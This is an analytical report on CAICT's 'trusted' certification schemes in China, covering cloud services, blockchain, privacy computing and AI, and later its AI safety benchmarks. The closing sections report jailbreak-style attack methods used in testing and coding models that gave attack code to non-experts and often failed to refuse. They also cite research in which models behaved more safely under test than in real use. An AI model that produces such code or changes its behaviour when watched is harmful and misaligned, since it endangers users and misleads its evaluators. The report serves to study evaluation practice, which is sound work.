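# CAICT's "trusted" evaluations in China, from Trusted Cloud to trustworthy AI

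## CAICT and the Trusted Cloud scheme of 2013 and 2014

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a public research institute in Beijing, directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Since 2013 it has examined commercial technology products against written standards and labelled those that meet them "trusted" (可信). It began with cloud computing services, under the name Trusted Cloud (可信云), and later added labels for blockchain, privacy computing and artificial intelligence.

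The institute goes back to a research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications that dates from 1957. It became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and replaced that ministry's name with MIIT's in 2008, according to its member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry body. It still had the 2008 name when Trusted Cloud began, and it appears in English texts of the time as the China Academy of Telecommunication Research, or CATR.

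In a submission to the International Telecommunication Union, summarised in ITU (2025), China says that CAICT does policy research, standards development, testing and industry consultation. *Profile* (2018), by the American think tank New America, adds that CAICT's experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, sit on working groups for national information security standards, and help oversee industry alliances for the ministry. Sometimes one unit combines these jobs. CAICT's *Introduction to CTTL Terminal Labs* describes a laboratory that writes product standards and test methods and also tests products. The institute that tests a company's product may therefore also have written the standard and advise the ministry that regulates the company. People who wrote a test method presumably know how to run it, but they are less well placed to notice if it measures the wrong thing.

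### How Trusted Cloud began

In a public cloud, many customers rent computing power and storage from one provider over a network. Chinese buyers were wary of it in the early 2010s. The institute's president, Cao Shumin, said the institute's own survey had found that more than half of users had doubts about security, reliability or service quality. She also conceded that some services on the market did not follow proper norms. The state operator China Telecom reported her remarks in *中国电信云服务首批通过可信云服务认证* (2014), the announcement of its first Trusted Cloud results. *Government-Certified Public Cloud Providers Can Ease Cloud Concerns In China*, a note by the market research firm Forrester, listed data privacy, the location of data, loss of control and security as the main barriers. The market was still small. China Daily (2014) reported that the institute expected it to reach 6.28 billion yuan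 (about $1 billion) in 2014, up 31.9 percent from the previous year.

In May 2013 the institute, the three big telecom operators, the main internet companies and equipment makers set up a Trusted Cloud Service Working Group. Huanqiu's *2014可信云服务大会在京召开 披露首批认证名单* (2014), the fullest news report on the first results, says the group wrote a *Reference Framework for Cloud Computing Service Agreements* and a series of assessment methods, then examined services against them. Tencent Cloud's *Trusted Cloud Services Certification* (2018) mentions a third document, on operating procedure. The group took Japan, South Korea and Germany as models.

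The scheme formally belonged to two industry bodies, the Cloud Computing Development and Policy Forum, which had created the working group, and the Data Center Alliance (数据中心联盟). According to Ping Cloud's *Trusted cloud service certification*, a provider's page, the alliance organised the work and the institute carried it out. The forum and the institute also had people in common. He Baohong spoke for the forum as its secretary-general in January 2014, and China Daily identified him that July as head of the institute's internet standardization office.

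Chinese-language accounts support a smaller government role in the scheme than China Daily and Forrester described. In these accounts, MIIT gave "guidance", the institute and the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) hosted the conference, and the two industry bodies ran the assessment. China Daily reported that the ministry itself granted the certificates, and Forrester told its readers that government policy now guaranteed cloud providers' service promises and that the law protected them. According to China Telecom, Wen Ku, head of the ministry's communications development department, said the work relied on non-governmental organisations (民间组织). This was true of the scheme's legal form, but the institute at its centre belonged to the ministry.

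Companies whose services were being evaluated also helped write the standard. China Telecom said it was one of the working group's main members, and that it helped draft the standard and took part in the testing and expert review, while two of its own products went through the process. It does not make clear whether its staff judged other companies' services in the expert review or only answered questions about their own.

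### The sixteen items

The core of the examination was the service-level agreement (SLA), the part of a cloud contract in which the provider promises a certain quality of service. The working group divided what such an agreement should cover into sixteen items in three groups:

- Data management, six items: how durably the provider stores data, whether it can destroy them, whether the customer can move them elsewhere, how the provider keeps them private, what the customer is entitled to know about them, and whether they are open to review.
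- Service quality, six items: functions, availability, elasticity (how readily the customer gets more or less capacity), recovery from faults, network performance, and the accuracy of metering.
- Protection of rights, four items: terms for changing or ending the service, compensation, restrictions on the user, and exemptions from liability for the provider.

Ping An Cloud lists service change and termination as separate items, for a total of seventeen, while China Telecom combines them, for a total of sixteen. The sixteen items contained 62 sub-items. Ping An Cloud and Tencent Cloud both repeat the claim that the items cover 90 percent of what a provider needs to promise or disclose to users, but neither explains where the figure comes from.

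Availability is the share of time a service works. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a promise of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of downtime, 99.95 percent about 22 minutes, and 99.99 percent a little over four. The exemption clause can allow much more. If the contract excludes planned maintenance, a provider can switch a service off for four hours of maintenance one night and still report 99.99 percent.

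Durability, unlike availability, concerns files that are lost permanently. A customer who stores a million files should expect to lose ten a year at an annual durability of 99.999 percent, and one every thousand years at 99.9999999 percent. Metering accuracy affects the bill. A customer who runs 100 virtual servers through a 30-day month uses 72,000 server-hours, so a one percent overcount adds 720 hours, the same as paying for an extra server all month.

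These figures only illustrate the terms and are not the scheme's pass marks. The scheme seems to have worked mainly by comparing what providers promised with what they delivered. China Telecom handed over its service agreements, product white papers, fault reports and operating logs, and gave technical support while the assessors tested functions, metering, data migration, privacy, network access and resource allocation. Experts then reviewed the results and concluded that the company was legally qualified, that its promises were complete and in proper form, and that its actual capability matched them. There was also some minimum level, since the company lists "reasonable" availability and network performance that meets the standard, without giving numbers for either.

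A pass meant that a provider had made the expected promises and appeared able to keep them. It did not rank services, so one that promised 99.9 percent and one that promised 99.99 percent could both qualify if the assessors found the lower figure reasonable.

### The first results

At a conference in Beijing on 15 and 16 July 2014, the organisers published what they called the first batch, which had 35 services from 19 providers. Huanqiu's full list has 16 cloud hosts (virtual servers for rent), nine object storage services (which keep files) and seven databases. It also has an application platform, a block storage service (in effect a rented hard disk) and a high-speed storage service. The list included services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, China Telecom and China Mobile, but none from China Unicom, the third big telecom operator.

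The same report also lists 33 providers with 54 services that had "enquired about or taken part in" the assessment (咨询或参评). Because it doesn't separate the services that only enquired from those that were assessed, the exact pass rate can't be calculated. The 35 services that passed would be about 65 percent if all 54 were assessed, and 100 percent if the other 19 had only enquired.

The first actual pass rate I found is for the third batch. In February 2015, ChinaCache (2015), a content delivery company, reported that 33 providers had entered 50 services and that 32 of these, from 20 providers, had passed, a rate of 64 percent. The similarity to 35 out of 54 seems to be a coincidence, since the two denominators count different things. Even the 64 percent is weak evidence of how strict the assessment was, because it does not separate services that performed badly from those that had other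 problems, such as incomplete paperwork.

Most foreign providers did not apply. Gao (2014), in *Certificate clears way for cloud service providers*, reported that Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services were among those that had not. But Forrester saw a benefit for Microsoft's Azure, because its Chinese operator, 21Vianet, had passed the evaluation for servers and storage. 21Vianet's certification is evidence about Azure only if the certified services were Azure.

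The July list was called the "first batch", although the forum had already announced first results in January. China Telecom dates that announcement to 16 January 2014 and says that certificates would follow in April, while Forrester dates it to 17 January and counts ten providers. The July batch most likely included those ten and added nine more. China Telecom, ChinaCache and 21Vianet had all passed by early 2014, and all three are on the July list. In July, China Telecom's *中国电信天翼云独家荣获“可信云2013-2014年度政务云服务奖”* (2014) described the company's cloud host and object storage, the two products that had passed in January, as part of the first batch. ChinaCache also counts its early-2014 pass as part of the first batch. The certificates seem to have been delayed from April, since Huanqiu reports that the organisers issued them at the July conference.

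### One year of validity, with monitoring

Certificates were valid for one year, during which the organisers planned to monitor the services. According to Huanqiu, they had already begun monitoring cloud hosts and application platforms. They recorded the availability, basic configuration and performance of individual hosts, and the status of every service on the platforms. Users could look up the results on the Data Center Alliance's website.

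For a buyer, this monitoring was arguably worth more than the certificate. Documents and a test show a service at one moment, usually one the provider has prepared for, while ongoing measurement can catch outages at other times. How much the readings proved depended on details that Huanqiu leaves out, such as how many machines the organisers watched and how often. A probe that checks a server every five minutes can miss a four-minute outage, which is nearly all the downtime a 99.99 percent promise allows in a month. The sanction was also weak, because the readings served only as a "reference" when a certificate came up for review, and a bad year did not automatically end it.

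### Certification or assessment

Chinese law defines certification (认证) more narrowly than everyday Chinese, which uses the word for almost any certificate. Under the State Council's *中华人民共和国认证认可条例* (2003), the regulations on certification and accreditation, certification means that a certification body attests that a product, service or management system conforms to a technical specification or standard. Only bodies approved by the national certification regulator may do this. The current text, last revised in 2023, sets a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for unapproved certification. It also requires approved bodies to publish their fees, to have no ties of interest with government organs, and to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a product stops conforming. Approval was already part of the definition of a certification body when Trusted Cloud started. The *认证机构管理办法* (2011), issued by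 AQSIQ, the quality inspection authority at the time, describes such a body as a legally approved, independent legal person.

An assessment (评估 or 评测) is a test or review against a written standard, and the regulations set up no comparable approval for it. Laboratories do need their own official qualification before they issue test data to the public as proof. The market regulator, SAMR, tightened this rule in its *市场监管总局关于对检验检测机构资质认定实施“一单一库”管理的公告* (2026), which lets laboratories apply for the qualification, and use its official mark, only for tests on a fixed national list.

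CAICT has a certification body, the TL Certification Center. *China's Certification System for ICT Equipment*, a CAICT presentation (Ling, 2018), describes it as a department of the institute that certifies products and management systems. Its product range includes cables, batteries, power supplies and wireless equipment, but no cloud services. The 2014 accounts of Trusted Cloud name the forum, the alliance and the institute, but not the center or any other approved certification body. "Certification" in those accounts is therefore best read in its everyday sense.

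From the start, the scheme was called both an assessment and a certification. In January 2014 China Telecom described it as China's first "assessment system" for cloud service quality and, in the same sentence, gave its name as Trusted Cloud Service Certification. News reports that July mostly used 认证 (certification). By August 2017 the two words had different uses, at least in China Telecom's *中国电信天翼云引领“可信云”时代 获可信云云主机“五星+”最高级别认证* (2017), where the company takes part in the Trusted Cloud assessment and receives certifications for its products. A year later *云服务行业信用管理蓝皮书（2018年）* (栗, 徐 and colleagues, 2018), a blue book written at CAICT, described the work since 2013 as Trusted Cloud "standards and assessment" (标准和评估). The tenth batch was published that same month as a list of services that had passed the assessment. Providers, who have services to sell, have kept using "certification", the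 stronger term. It appears in the headline of China Telecom's *可信云”成绩单出炉!天翼云获最高信用评级3A级认证!* (2018), and Huawei Cloud's *Trusted Cloud Service (TRUCS)* uses both words for the scheme on one page.

CAICT may have changed its wording out of legal caution or to match government policy, though none of these texts gives a reason. In January 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, published opinions on the development of cloud computing, available in English as DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Stimulating the Development of Cloud Computing Innovation* (2015). The State Council promised to support third-party bodies that evaluate and monitor the quality, reliability and security of cloud services, and called for the gradual building of "cloud computing trust systems". CAICT's later wording matches the Chinese phrase in this passage, which 栗 and colleagues quote as 评估测评 (assessment and testing). The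 passage does not use 认证 (certification).

The passage does not mention CAICT or Trusted Cloud, and it came about twenty months after the working group first met, so it cannot have prompted the scheme. But it meant the institute could cite a cabinet document, and 栗 and colleagues quote the passage immediately before describing Trusted Cloud.

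## How alliances and standards carried the label to blockchain, privacy computing and AI

CAICT began testing blockchain and AI products in 2018, and later gave its "trusted" label to privacy computing as well. The same five steps recur when it enters a new field, though their order varies. It publishes a white paper (a survey of the technology and its market), gathers companies into an alliance, drafts a standard with them, tests a first batch of products, and announces the results at a conference. Trusted Cloud went through the last four steps in 2013 and 2014. Blockchain is the clearest example among the newer fields.

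CAICT describes a similar approach as its general way of working. In its 2021 service catalogue, *产品服务导册*, it calls itself the only platform in China that connects research on new technology with standards, trials, testing and certification, and industry promotion. The entries for cloud, blockchain and AI all start with the government policies CAICT supported, then name the alliance it founded or leads. The cloud entry also covers the standards and the Trusted Cloud assessment.

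### Blockchain

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single participant can secretly change it. CAICT opened a "Trusted Blockchain Open Lab" in September 2017, according to TokenPost's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology joins R3 blockchain consortium*. In April 2018, CAICT started the Trusted Blockchain Initiative (可信区块链推进计划) with 158 companies. The initiative's working group first met in May, and its white paper came out on 5 September, according to Pandaily's *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology Releases Blockchain White Paper*.

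The conference came a month later. CAICT's programme, *Trusted Blockchain Summit 2018* (2018), gives the dates as 9 and 10 October and the hosts as CAICT, CCSA and the initiative. CAICT and CCSA had also hosted the Trusted Cloud conference. iYunbiao's news report from the summit, *工信部:积极构建完善区块链标准体系* (2018), says that the organisers announced the first batch of test results there and that the initiative had grown to 225 companies. The first results came about six months after the launch, compared with eight months for Trusted Cloud.

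This was quick for a field that, according to the same report, still had hardly any technical standards. Wang Zhiqin, a vice-president of CAICT, told the summit that the members had reached some consensus on group standards, which are voluntary standards that an association issues. Industry and international standards were to follow. So the first products probably went through tests that the members had only recently agreed on.

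*新基建产品手册* (April 2020), a manual of CAICT's services, lists tests of blockchain functions, performance and security. CAICT also tested blockchain services that cloud providers run for their customers, and particular uses such as tracing goods, supply-chain finance and storing evidence. It wrote a tool, TrustedBench, to benchmark performance. The tool is open source, so a company or a customer can in principle repeat a measurement.

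CAICT tested products for 42 organisations in 2018 and 20 in 2019. The manual does not explain the fall. Companies that had passed may have seen no need to return, or interest in blockchain may have declined. Even if all 42 organisations tested in 2018 belonged to the initiative, more than four-fifths of its members did not take a test that year, so most must have joined for reasons other than testing.

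Security testing followed a slightly different order, with the indicators announced before there were any results. CAICT led work on an international standard and two Chinese industry standards. DigiChina's *Translation: Chinese Researchers Take On Blockchain Security* (2018) names CCSA, again a partner, as co-publisher of CAICT's 2018 white paper on blockchain security. CAICT then presented 108 security indicators in 14 categories at a conference in 2019, and by April 2020 it was testing against them.

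### Privacy computing

Privacy computing (隐私计算) lets organisations analyse data together without showing each other the raw data. A bank and a phone operator can use it to look for fraud, for example, while each keeps its customer records to itself. 隐私计算联盟's *隐私计算白皮书（2022年）* (2022), a white paper by the Privacy Computing Alliance and CAICT's Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute, describes three main types of product:

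- Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography to calculate a joint result, and each party learns only its own output.
- Federated learning trains a shared model. Each party trains on its own data and passes on intermediate results in protected form.
- A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor in which a program can work on data that the rest of the machine cannot read.

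A CCSA committee on big data began drafting privacy computing standards in 2018, and CAICT's cloud institute and the privacy computing alliance lead that work. The alliance existed by December 2020, when the software company Transwarp attended a data management conference as a member (*星环科技作为信通院隐私计算联盟成员亮相2020数据资产管理大会*, 2020). The first edition of the white paper appeared in 2021.

By October 2022 CCSA had published eleven standards for privacy computing and was preparing eight more standards or series. Nine of the eleven cover the functions, performance and security of the three product types, with one standard for each combination. The other two cover the use of blockchain to support privacy computing and the use of privacy computing in finance.

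More than 100 organisations had passed the "trusted privacy computing" assessment by December 2022, and 38 percent of them supported more than one technique. The white paper does not give the number of products, the number of failures or the year of the first test. CAICT also assessed software in this field under another programme, the Zhuoxin Big Data Plan. In July 2021 Transwarp announced that its federated learning software had passed that programme's security assessment (*喜讯!星环科技联邦学习软件通过信通院“卓信大数据计划”安全专项评估认证*, 2021). A buyer comparing two suppliers would need to check which CAICT assessment each had passed.

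The performance tests are useful in practice because privacy computing is much slower than ordinary computing. In one task, two parties each hold 100 million records and want to find the ones they share without revealing the others. This took about half an hour in CAICT's tests, and close to an hour with a third party. According to the white paper, such times can be compared fairly only if every product runs on the same hardware and data.

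### Artificial intelligence

For AI, CAICT works through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which it founded and leads. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes, cites a count of more than 500 AIIA members, most of them large companies that did not specialise in AI. The survey dates CAICT's first AI evaluations to 2018.

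By April 2020 CAICT had three systems for evaluating AI, which it listed in its manual as benchmark, trusted AI and grading of intelligence. Elsewhere in the manual it gives examples:

- A benchmark for deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI. Zhang (2022), in *The evaluation of Artificial Intelligent chips*, presented it under AIIA's name, together with CAICT's tests of AI chips.
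- "Trusted" assessments of Chinese speech synthesis services and of platforms for training deep learning models.
- Grades of intelligence for smart speakers, face-recognition cameras, home cameras and educational robots.

CAICT had by then carried out more than a hundred AI evaluations for companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. It did not say how many of these evaluations were "trusted" assessments.

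The manual also shows that "trusted AI" assessments were available at least a year before CAICT published its white paper on trustworthy AI in 2021. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* dates the trustworthy AI evaluations to 2021, but the manual is earlier and comes from CAICT itself.

The batch numbering also points to an earlier start. According to announcements cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT opened its second batch of 2021 in September of that year and its eighth batch overall in February 2023. If it opened two batches a year throughout, the first would fall in the second half of 2019, though this is a rough estimate because the pace may have changed. The white paper did not start the scheme, but may have given it a broader rationale.

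### Three levels of standards

In the 2020 manual, CAICT divides its AI standards into three levels, with alliance standards as the base, industry standards as the main force, and international standards above them. The blockchain initiative had announced the same plan in 2018.

Alliance standards are the lowest level and the fastest to introduce. The Privacy Computing Alliance, for example, issued *隐私计算 跨平台互联互通 开放协议 第1部分* (2023), a protocol for finding shared records across different companies' platforms, and put it into effect the same day. Industry standards cover a whole sector, and CCSA develops many of those for telecommunications. CAICT and Chinese companies also propose international standards to bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the engineering association IEEE.

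CAICT can therefore start testing once an alliance has agreed on a text, and seek wider recognition later. This suits technologies that change every year, but it also means that the "standard" behind an early certificate may have had no approval outside the alliance.

| Label | Start | Alliance | Standard | What CAICT tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Cloud | Working group in May 2013, first results in January 2014 | Cloud Computing Development and Policy Forum; Data Center Alliance | Sixteen items on service agreements | Cloud services and their providers' promises |
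| Trusted blockchain | Initiative in April 2018, first results in October 2018 | Trusted Blockchain Initiative | Group standards first, industry and international standards planned | Functions, performance and security of blockchain products |
| Trusted privacy computing | Standards work from 2018, first test by 2022 at the latest | Privacy Computing Alliance | CCSA standards on functions, performance, security and use in finance | Products for joint analysis of data |
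| Trusted AI | On offer by April 2020 | AIIA | Alliance, industry and international standards | In 2020, speech synthesis services and model-training platforms |

Different parts of CAICT are involved in the labels. The head of its internet standardization office spoke for the Trusted Cloud forum in 2014, and its Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute works on privacy computing. Its Artificial Intelligence Department presented the chip benchmark in 2022. The trusted AI tests of 2021 came from an AI evaluation laboratory that CAICT houses for MIIT. In its manual, CAICT credits the blockchain tests only to CAICT as a whole.

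The 2020 manual and the 2021 catalogue show that CAICT used the same word and much the same steps for cloud services and AI, which makes some borrowing likely, but neither says that CAICT modelled its AI scheme on Trusted Cloud. The steps may be older than Trusted Cloud. CAICT also leads the group that prepared China's 5G networks. Three ministries helped to set up that group in 2013, the year Trusted Cloud began. Its members include telecom operators, equipment makers and chip companies, and it has working groups for network technology, trials and international standards. CAICT could have brought this way of working from telecommunications to cloud services and AI separately.

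### What "trusted" came to mean

In Trusted Cloud, "trusted" referred mainly to whether a provider could keep its promises. With blockchain, the label moved to the product, and the word became harder to interpret. CAICT's summit programme described blockchain as a way to establish trust without a central party, yet a buyer who relies on a "trusted blockchain" certificate has to trust a central party, CAICT, about the software. The label and the technology involve different senses of "trust", but the two are compatible, since a badly written blockchain can fail like any other program.

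"Trusted" also has other meanings in privacy computing. In "trusted execution environment", it refers to protected hardware, which a product can contain without having passed any CAICT test. Secure multi-party computation is attractive because it needs no trusted third party. CAICT's label for these products concerns whether the software has the expected functions, runs fast enough and protects the data.

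The "trusted" label has its broadest meaning in AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* divides the 2021 evaluations into product and service testing, application maturity, and trustworthiness risk. The first two seem mainly to measure usefulness, such as the quality of machine translation. The survey found the programme had limited relevance to safety.

CAICT's public case for trustworthy AI, however, was largely about harm. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a CAICT presentation (Wang, 2023), listed doubts about self-driving systems, a pair of glasses that reportedly fooled the face recognition on 19 phones, deepfakes, leaks of personal data, and algorithms that users cannot inspect. By 2024 CAICT also had a separate benchmark for AI safety.

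These are different reasons to trust a system, and one does not imply another. A speech synthesis service may produce clear, natural Chinese and still make it easy to imitate someone's voice without permission. If CAICT tested only the quality of the speech, a buyer could not infer from the word "trusted" that the service guards against impersonation. Buyers therefore learn more from the name of the individual test than from the label.

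The 2021 catalogue also extends the word "trusted" to assessments of smart hardware and telemedicine systems, which makes the label more familiar but less specific.

### Companies that help write their own tests

The obvious objection to these alliances is that companies help write the standards for their own products. The companies could favour what their products already do, leave out areas where their products are weak, or set requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

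At the 2018 blockchain summit, Guo Rui, a vice-president of Tencent's financial technology business, argued for standards that would define which functions are compulsory and what counts as a pass. At the same event, the organisers announced that Tencent's blockchain had come first in the tests. An outsider might worry when a company publicly calls for a standard and benefits from one on the same day. However, the news report does not explain what the ranking measured or who drafted the test, so it is not evidence that Tencent influenced the test.

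A company's approach can also appear in standards at several levels. Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, proposed an ITU standard on "shared machine learning", published in 2021, and a related IEEE standard. AIIA has its own standard on shared learning systems. The white paper that lists all three does not name the drafters of the AIIA standard, but a company active at every level would have several chances to shape the rules for its own technology.

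The usual reply is that, in a new field, the engineers who build the products know best where they fail and which requirements are realistic. Guo argued partly along these lines, saying that without common definitions each vendor would describe its product in its own terms. Companies are also more likely to use a standard they helped write, and buyers benefit little from a standard that nobody uses.

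Competition within an alliance also gives some protection, because the other members would probably resist a rule that openly favoured one supplier. The contributors to the 2022 privacy computing white paper included Ant, JD, Tencent and Baidu, which compete with one another, as well as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Bank of Communications. Banks are among the main users of the technology. Internationally, IEEE's *Interworking Framework for Privacy-Preserving Computation* lists CAICT in a group with Tencent, Alipay, China Mobile and the electricity company State Grid.

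This protection is weakest where suppliers share an interest that buyers do not. Interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together, may be such a case. Buyers want it because otherwise they may have to install a separate system for each partner. Suppliers have to change their products and give up some of what distinguishes them from competitors, and the white paper says that for some suppliers interoperability is not an urgent need. CCSA had published eleven privacy computing standards while its series on interoperability was still in preparation. This delay is what one would expect if suppliers had held the work back, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the products use different algorithms and designs that are technically hard to connect.

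CAICT is a partial check on the companies, because it belongs to the ministry and sells none of the products. But it has its own interest in new standards, since each one gives it another test to offer. In 2020 it was also advising AI companies on standards under AIIA's evaluation system.

The objection is stronger for AI than it was for cloud services. Cloud assessors could check a provider's service against its contract, which a customer could read and hold the provider to. A speech synthesis service usually comes with no promise about how natural it will sound or how hard it will be to misuse, so the people who draft the standard decide what is good enough.

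## How an AI product gets a certificate, and what is tested

In May 2026 CAICT invited companies to enter a new assessment of AI marketing and customer-service platforms, which businesses use to answer customers, phone them and recommend products. The invitation covers only the start of the application process. The best evidence for the later steps comes from a certificate for a car website's AI model and from the timetable of CAICT's 2026 safety assessments.

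### From the call to the certificate

A joint working group of CCSA and the China Advertising Association wrote the standard, *AI Marketing Customer Service Platform Capability Requirements*, before the evaluation began. It has two numbers, T/CCSA 737-2025 and T/CAAAD 005-2025, and the T marks a group standard. The call for entries covers only this standard.

CAICT issued the call through its laboratory, CTTL Terminal Labs. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest of industry news, lists the call under 18 to 23 May. The deadline was 30 June, so companies had about six weeks. They could scan a QR code and fill in an online form, or contact the laboratory.

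The call was open to organisations that had already built a marketing and customer-service platform or a related product, such as an automatic calling system, a call centre, a tool that assists human agents, or a knowledge base from which an AI model draws its answers. The laboratory planned to concentrate on six areas:

- technical architecture and service processes
- the platform's AI functions
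- recommendations and marketing guidance
- contact-centre functions
- interfaces with other systems
- data security

Some of these products have little in common. A knowledge base makes no phone calls, so the contact-centre requirements can hardly apply to it. Unless the certificate shows which parts the laboratory tested, two companies could hold the same certificate after quite different tests. The six areas may also leave out parts of the standard. In the call, CAICT advises buyers to check whether a platform has sound arrangements for human review, but the list does not name human review, though it may come under service processes.

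The call has no information on which documents a company must submit, how the laboratory runs the tests, whether experts review the results, what counts as a pass, what the assessment costs, or how long a certificate lasts. The new assessment may work like Trusted Cloud, which had a document check, tests and an expert review in 2014, but that is a guess based on a scheme for a different kind of product from twelve years earlier.

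Autohome, the car website, seems to have received the first certificate in its field before the industry had agreed on any standard, the reverse of the order for marketing platforms. CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform* announced the certificate for Autohome's Cangjie, a multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text. The laboratory had written the test method itself, numbered FG-Z18-0007-02. It tested general abilities, abilities specific to the car business, multimodal abilities, and security and compliance, and concluded that the model met its requirements. It then invited other car companies to help develop standards for the field.

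Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reported the timetable of the safety assessments in his ChinAI newsletter (*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Chinese companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results.

| Step | Marketing platforms, 2026 | Autohome's model | Safety assessments, 2026 |
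|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Online form or direct contact, by 30 June | No details | Open to Chinese companies |
| Standard | Group standard | The laboratory's own method | CAICT's safety benchmark |
| Documents | No details | No details | No details |
| Tests | Six areas | General, car-related and multimodal abilities; security and compliance | Five categories, in June and July |
| Expert review | No details | No details | No details |
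| Outcome | No details | Certificate for meeting the requirements | Certificate |
| Announcement | No details | By CAICT | By CAICT |

The gaps matter most for expert review, because if a panel can overrule or reinterpret a test result, a buyer would want to know who sits on it.

### Ability tests and levels

Some AI assessments award a level instead of a simple pass. In January 2025 CAICT's Institute of Artificial Intelligence launched an evaluation of multimodal models, using a standard that more than 60 organisations developed together. According to *A First in China*, an announcement by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, the evaluation has four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing) and more than 30 indicators. SenseTime's SenseNova Unified Large Model was the first in China to reach the highest level, 4+.

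A level condenses all these indicators into one grade, so its meaning depends on how CAICT combines them. SenseTime does not explain this or describe the lower levels. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 for understanding images and 55 for generating video. Its average of 75 might earn it a high level, but if every indicator had to reach 60, the video score would keep it from that level. A buyer who needs video would want to know which rule CAICT used. SenseTime's announcement shows only that 4+ is the top grade and that no other Chinese model had received it before.

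The grade may also reflect more than the model's ability. SenseTime lists coverage across industries, diversity of applications and ease of use among the results. A company with many customers might do well on coverage even with an ordinary model.

CAICT was still working on a broader industry standard for sorting large models into levels in January 2026, when it published *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, its report on the AI industry. In it, CAICT also criticizes ability tests around the world. Most still work like school exams. Some developers cheat on rankings, and methods for detecting whether a model saw the questions in training are immature. AI models that mark other models' answers have biases, and the best-known question sets differ greatly from real use. CAICT did not direct these criticisms at its own certificates, but a multimodal evaluation could have the same problems.

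### What the safety assessments cover

The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and the 2026 assessments cover both. Ding gives an example from each of their five categories:

- AI models themselves: the safety of models that write computer code.
- AI platforms: the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models.
- Applications: AI functions in smartphones.
- AI used for security: agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, which automate security work.
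- Infrastructure: the "autonomy rate" of AI coding.

The fourth category partly tests how well an agent finds weaknesses in other systems, and an agent can do this well without being safe itself. So a company could hold a certificate from CAICT's safety assessments for a product whose own behaviour CAICT had not examined.

CAICT does not seem to have published results from the 2026 round by early December, four months after the planned end of testing.

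It has published more about how it builds its safety benchmark, which it began in 2024 with AIIA and more than 30 organisations. According to its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), the benchmark has more than a million test items. They cover more than 30 types of safety problem across basic legal and social limits, data security and social ethics. Testers also use over 20 attack methods, which are ways of presenting a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. A second version of the framework, from 2025, has five dimensions: content, protection, applications, particular settings, and frontier risks, which come with the most advanced models.

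For coding models, CAICT built a separate set of more than 15,000 test items, partly drawn from real open-source software. The set covers nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 methods of attack, which makes 1,638 possible combinations. If CAICT spread the items evenly, the results for each combination would rest on only about nine items.

Even a test with very many items may make a model look safer than it is if the model can recognise that it is being tested. CAICT cites research in which models with strong reasoning behaved more safely under test than in realistic use.

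"Safe" can also mean different things in different countries. CAICT observed in a November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Concordia AI, which summarised the report in its newsletter AI Safety in China, was surprised that it did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. A buyer outside China might find that a Chinese safety certificate omits some questions they care about and includes some that are irrelevant to them.

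### Fifteen coding models

The November report also contained the first full results of a test that CAICT released in July 2025. The test covered 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

The test covered both accidental failures, such as faulty code, and deliberate misuse. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts by asking for it in ordinary language, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of requests in advanced attacks. They resisted 53.7 percent of the time when testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. CAICT also found errors in the models' explanations of code, but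 Concordia AI reports that CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower there.

These results are much more informative than a certificate because they show what went wrong and how often. They are also less useful to developers as advertising, because 11 of the 15 models were a medium or high risk by CAICT's own measure.

Neither Ding nor Concordia AI mentions an application by the three developers, and CAICT did not need one, because anyone can download and test an open-source model. CAICT's general ability benchmark, 方升 (FactTesting), also includes models from OpenAI and Google, which presumably did not apply. The coding test may therefore have been CAICT's own research rather than a commissioned test, but this is an inference. That would help explain why CAICT reported high risks in this case, while the announcements about Autohome and SenseTime contain only good news.

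CAICT named the developers, but Ding notes that most of the results in the report are anonymous. It is not possible to tell from the totals which developer's models were the two rated high risk. However, only four models in the whole test rated better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. At most two were high risk, so at least three were medium. No similar conclusion is possible about DeepSeek or Zhipu.

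CAICT sometimes names the models it reports on. It and Ant Group reported that 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories of content. Elsewhere in the report, CAICT said that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose 200 percent under attack. The rate therefore tripled, which could mean a rise from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent. Without the model's name or the starting rate, a buyer can do little with the figure.

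### How regularly CAICT updates its safety tests

In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates", with new results every quarter. The SuperCLUE-Safety project page had last been updated in January 2024, and the Flames page in December 2023. Ding repeated the judgement in 2026, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

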